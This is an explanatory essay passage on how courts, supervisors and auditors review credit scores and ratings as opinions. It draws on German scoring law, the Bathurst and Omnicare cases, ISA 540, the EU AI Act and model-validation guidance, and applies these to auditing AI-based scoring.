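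A merchant had more success before the Frankfurt court of appeal in April 2015 (24 U 82/14). According to exali's *Scoring*, a blog post from a broker that sells liability insurance to credit bureaus, he learned from a supplier that his rating was poor. He requested his file and found that a bureau had given him the worst possible risk rating, although he had always paid on time. The bureau had counted his sector and legal form against him and treated missing information as negative. It defended the rating as an opinion, but the judges found the data unsuitable.

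German law at the time required credit scores to use data that a recognised statistical method could show to be relevant. It also prohibited scores based on addresses alone, according to a newsletter from the law firm GÖRG.

The merchant's sector and legal form may well have been recorded correctly, but to provide a factual basis for a rating, entries must be relevant to the risk as well as true. Whether they are relevant is partly an empirical question. If repayment records showed that firms with little information on file default more often, a bureau would have statistical grounds for treating missing information as a warning, but hardly for giving such a firm the worst rating.

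### Six conditions for a lawful score

*Scoring* (Krämer, 2021), a guide from the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, lists six conditions that a credit score must meet. The table gives an example of each condition, based on Krämer's, and adds a way for a reviewer to check whether the condition is met.

| Condition | Example of a breach | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
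| The bureau complied with data protection law | It counts a settled debt that it should have deleted after three years | Verify the dates |
| The facts are correct | It copies a false claim about a man's income from the internet without asking him | Verify the claim at its source |
| There is enough data for a forecast | The only usable item in the file is the person's age | Review what is missing |
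| A scientific statistical method shows that the data are suitable | An insurer counts how long it has known the customer | Review the statistical evidence |
| The bureau assessed the individual | It counts unpaid bills of other people in the same building | Verify which data entered the score |
| The bureau can give a comprehensible reason with a factual core | It advises against all business with a man because he has several unpaid bills | Review the reason |

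In the last example, the unpaid bills were real and the bureau could have reported them. But a score is a forecast, so the bureau also had to consider whether the man was likely to miss more payments or to recover. Krämer notes that a long business closure ordered by the authorities could justify a poor score even for somebody with no unpaid bills.

SCHUFA's new score fits some of these conditions badly. Krämer says a bureau can't justify a rating merely with statistics or a sum of points, but SCHUFA publishes a sum of points. He also says the number of credit inquiries reveals nothing about a person's financial behaviour, partly because it depends on other people's decisions, but SCHUFA's score gives inquiries considerable weight. However, his guide is older than the score, and a different state's authority supervises SCHUFA. His claim about inquiries is also factual, so SCHUFA's repayment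 records could prove it wrong.

The condition of individual assessment must allow a score to use group data, because every credit score compares a person with others. Krämer objects to ratings based mainly on general statistics or the state of an industry. A bureau may use a trade's average to show whether a particular firm does better or worse.

He also says that a bureau may normally rely on a debt collector's report of an unpaid bill unless it has reason to doubt it. But if the bureau adopts another bureau's valuation, such as a figure for a man's art collection, it is responsible for that valuation. By the same reasoning, a bank that builds another company's risk score into its own could not blame the supplier if the supplier's score had no proper basis.

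A person can't have a credit score deleted merely because they disagree with it. Krämer limits deletion to scores with calculation errors, illogical conclusions or an absurd result. The person normally has to prove the fault, which is difficult without seeing the calculation, so German courts may let them begin with a suspicion if they have some grounds for it. The credit bureau must then name the facts that decided the score, and if it doesn't, the court treats the allegation as admitted. OLG München held in 2025 that automated scoring is not unlawful as such, so a claimant must show a specific fault in their own case.

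### An AAA rating without reasonable grounds

In an Australian case, the court examined the reasoning behind an opinion much more closely. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created complex notes whose value depended on the price of insuring companies' debts against default. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated them AAA, its highest grade, meaning an "extremely strong" capacity to repay. Local councils in New South Wales bought some of the notes and lost more than 90% of their investment in the financial crisis.

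In *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court upheld a judgment against S&P. The judges accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that an agency that publishes one also conveys that it has reasonable grounds for the opinion and formed it with reasonable care. S&P had no reasonable grounds for its AAA rating and had not taken reasonable care, so the rating was misleading.

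The faults were in the model. The notes earned income by insuring corporate debt worth up to 15 times the investors' money. If the notes lost value, their rules required them to insure more debt to recover the losses. Their safety therefore depended heavily on how much the price of this insurance, called the *spread*, would fluctuate.

S&P assumed a volatility of 15% a year. It took this number from ABN AMRO, the bank that wanted the rating, instead of calculating it from market data, which would have given a much higher figure. S&P's assumptions about the level of spreads were also too favourable.

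A simplified calculation shows how much the volatility mattered. Suppose the spread is 0.4 percentage points and the contracts run for five years. With a volatility of 15%, a typical yearly change is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 points, and a bad year might bring a rise of twice that, or 0.12. The loss is then roughly

0.12% × 5 × 15 = 9%

of the investors' money. With a volatility of 30%, a similarly bad year would cost 18%. A rise of 1.2 points, which the lower figure makes practically impossible, would cost 90%.

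The courts looked at what S&P could have known when it issued the rating. The notes' collapse did not by itself prove that the rating was unreasonable, since even a properly rated investment can fail. The trial judge reviewed S&P's method and concluded from it that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA. She did not have to say which lower grade would have been right.

S&P's published disclaimers, which stated that its ratings were opinions and that investors should not rely on them, did not protect it. S&P produced the rating for investors, and a local council could not rebuild the model itself. S&P was liable even though it had no contract with the councils.

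### What an opinion implies about its basis

The US Supreme Court considered a simpler statement of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had said in a document for investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued Omnicare over payments it had received from drug manufacturers, and investors claimed the statement had misled them.

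Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the court distinguished three ways of attacking a statement of opinion. Investors can't win merely because a sincere belief turned out to be wrong, but they can win if the company didn't hold the belief or if the sentence contains a false fact. For example, "I believe our televisions have the best picture because we use a patented technology" is false if there is no patent.

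The third way concerns what the company left out. A reader who sees "we believe our conduct is lawful" will normally assume that somebody looked into the question. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement can mislead even if the belief is sincere. But the company needn't report every doubt. A reasonable investor would not expect to hear that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

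The ruling interprets a law on share offerings, so a borrower couldn't rely on it against a credit bureau. But an auditor can apply the same test to an AI output by asking what work a reasonable reader would assume was behind it, and whether that work was done. "Having reviewed your file, I consider you a high risk" implies that the system opened the file, which the auditor can check in the system's log. A vendor that writes "we believe our score treats men and women equally" implies that it compared the results for both. If the comparison found a large gap, the vendor may still sincerely believe its statement, perhaps because it blames a small sample, but it has withheld the result the reader most needed to know.

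The American test is narrower than the Australian one. In *Bathurst*, the lack of reasonable grounds was enough to make the rating misleading. Under *Omnicare*, investors must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge whose omission misled them, and Kagan acknowledged that this is difficult. An auditor with access to internal records can find such facts more easily than an investor can.

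### Supervisors who may not change a rating

The EU's regulation on credit rating agencies (1060/2009) bars public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. Governments have a motive to interfere because the agencies rate government debt. If a finance ministry could have its country's downgrade reversed, investors would learn little from the rating.

Credit rating agencies must use methods that are "rigorous, systematic, continuous and subject to validation based on historical experience, including back-testing". Back-testing means comparing past ratings with what happened afterwards. Suppose that over ten years 2% of the companies an agency graded B defaulted, but 3% of those it graded A. The companies graded A should have defaulted less often. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, could demand that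 the agency explain how it validated its method, but could not tell it to give a particular company a B.

In 2020 ESMA, the EU's supervisor of credit rating agencies, fined the German agency Scope Ratings 640,000 euros without deciding what the right ratings were. The main reason was that Scope had not systematically applied its own published method for covered bonds. A supervisor can establish that from the published method and the rating files, without judging how safe the bonds are.

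A rule that bars supervisors from interfering with an agency's methods is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires those methods to be rigorous. A supervisor who finds a method insufficiently rigorous will in practice push the agency to change it. The two rules are compatible only if the supervisor identifies the problem and lets the agency decide how to fix it.

### Three ways to audit an estimate

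Accountants have the most developed routine for reviewing opinions, because company accounts are full of estimates, such as what a pending lawsuit will cost or how many customers will not pay. Under the international auditing standard ISA 540, auditors can use one or more of three approaches.

Auditors can look at events up to the date of their report. Suppose a company sets aside 2 million euros for a lawsuit in its December accounts, then settles the case for 2.6 million in February, before the auditor signs the report. The settlement is strong evidence that 2 million was too little.

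They can test how the company made the estimate. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans of 5,000 euros each, expects 14% to default and expects to lose 60% of the money on each default. Its estimated loss is

1,000 × 0.14 × 5,000 × 0.60 = 420,000 euros

The auditor recalculates this, checks the list of loans and compares the 14% and the 60% with past results. If the bank used 70% last year, the auditor asks what has changed.

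Auditors can also make their own estimate, as a single figure or a range. If the evidence supports a default rate of 13% to 17% and a loss of 55% to 65% on defaulted loans, the range is 357,500 to 552,500 euros. The bank's estimate of 420,000 falls within it, so the auditor can accept that figure even if they would have chosen 450,000. If the bank had reported 330,000, the auditor would treat the accounts as wrong by at least 27,500, the distance to the nearest end of the range.

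ISA 540 allows the auditor's range to include only amounts that the evidence supports and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Without this limit, an auditor could accept default rates anywhere from 5% to 40% and so approve almost any estimate.

Auditors must also compare earlier estimates with the actual results, though a difference does not necessarily mean that the estimate was wrong when the company made it. They must also look for signs of bias across estimates. If each of a company's ten estimates lies at the end of the range that increases its profit, every one may be acceptable by itself, but together they suggest that management is steering the result. An auditor of credit scores could similarly check whether a bureau always scores applicants from one district at the harsh end of the defensible range. Reviewing a single score would not reveal this problem.

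All three approaches also apply to AI outputs. An auditor can wait for the outcome, test the data and assumptions, or run a second model as a benchmark, though the two models may make the same errors.

### Applying the idea to AI

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on technology law and ethics at Oxford, proposed a legal right along these lines in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They were responding to a gap left by the CJEU's rulings on exam scripts and residence permits. European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data they supply, but little over what companies conclude from it.

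Their right would cover *high-risk inferences*, which invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. Before relying on such an inference, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

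Under the proposal, a lender that treats late-night phone use as a sign of poor credit risk would have to show that the correlation holds up in new data. It would also have to justify using people's sleeping hours at all, however accurate the predictions. The proposal usefully separates whether an inference is reliable from whether its basis is acceptable. But "acceptable" needs a standard, and the right would be weak if each company set its own. Courts would have to develop a standard case by case, or legislators would have to list prohibited grounds, as Krämer's guide does for the payment habits of neighbours.

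The proposal has not become law, though the EU's AI Act has some similar requirements. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation, declare how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. Lenders that use such a system must assess how it may affect fundamental rights.

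These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and it sets no limit on the risk of default that lenders may accept. It may not cover every score, since it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A bureau that uses a short table of points might argue that the Act doesn't apply to its scores, though the argument is weaker if a learning algorithm set the points.

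In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on checking models, aimed at keeping banks safe. Under the guidance, a bank should examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor whether it keeps working as intended, and compare its predictions with outcomes. This applied to purchased models too, so a vendor's trade secrets did not excuse a bank from checking.

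The guidance also called for *effective challenge*, which means criticism from people who are competent, independent of the model's developers and influential enough to bring about changes. Without that influence, a validation team could document a scorecard's faults and the lending department could still launch it unchanged. An auditor can check for influence by looking for cases in which criticism delayed or changed a model.

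### When the method is sound but the judgement seems wrong

Reviewing only the method can let bad judgements stand. A credit bureau might use correct data, a recognised formula and a well-documented cut-off, and still give a poor rating to a firm that is able to pay its debts. Confirming that the bureau followed its procedure would not help the firm.

When a bad rating drives a company into insolvency, an outsider who sees only the rating and the insolvency will think the bureau was right. Becker considers such a case, in which partners leave and lenders refuse new credit. If the rating was unlawful, the company can claim damages, but a court then has to estimate how the company would have done without the rating. If it would have failed a year later anyway, the damages cover only the lost year.

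The usual reply is that a reviewer who replaces the judgement makes a choice that belongs to someone else. The lender that set its cut-off at 9% expected to lose 162 euros on an applicant with a 14% risk. An auditor who made it accept 1,000 such applicants, because their interests should count as much as the lender's, would cost the lender an expected 162,000 euros to satisfy the auditor's own idea of fairness. A parliament may decide to do that because, unlike the auditor, it is elected, and voters can remove it if they disagree.

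This reply is convincing for the choice of standard, but it doesn't justify deferring to experts on everything. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited deference to examiners in a 1991 case about candidates who had failed their law exams. Until then, courts had largely left marking to the examiners. The judges ruled that an examiner may not mark an answer as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has supported it with weighty arguments. Courts must check this, with experts' help if necessary. Examiners kept their discretion over judgements that depend on comparing candidates, such as how difficult a question was, because a court that sees a single script can't reconstruct the comparison.

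That reason for deference is weaker for an AI system. An auditor who has the model and the data can rerun it on thousands of other applicants and check the results. The model also lacks the kind of experience that a doctor might claim is lost when reasons are written down. The remaining reason to defer is the lender's right to decide which risks to take with its own money, but that right doesn't cover errors about how large the risks are.

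Reviewers who find a fault often send the decision back to whoever made it. This leaves the judgement with the people responsible for it, but they may reach the same decision again and only document it better. The accountants' range offers some protection against this. For example, if a bureau gives a firm a 40% risk of default, and a reviewer finds that every defensible combination of data and method gives a figure between 5% and 12%, the reviewer can reject the 40% without claiming to know the true figure. If the bureau then revises its figure to 12%, the reviewer should accept it. A lender with a cut-off of 9% will still refuse the loan, but the firm can then object only to the cut-off.
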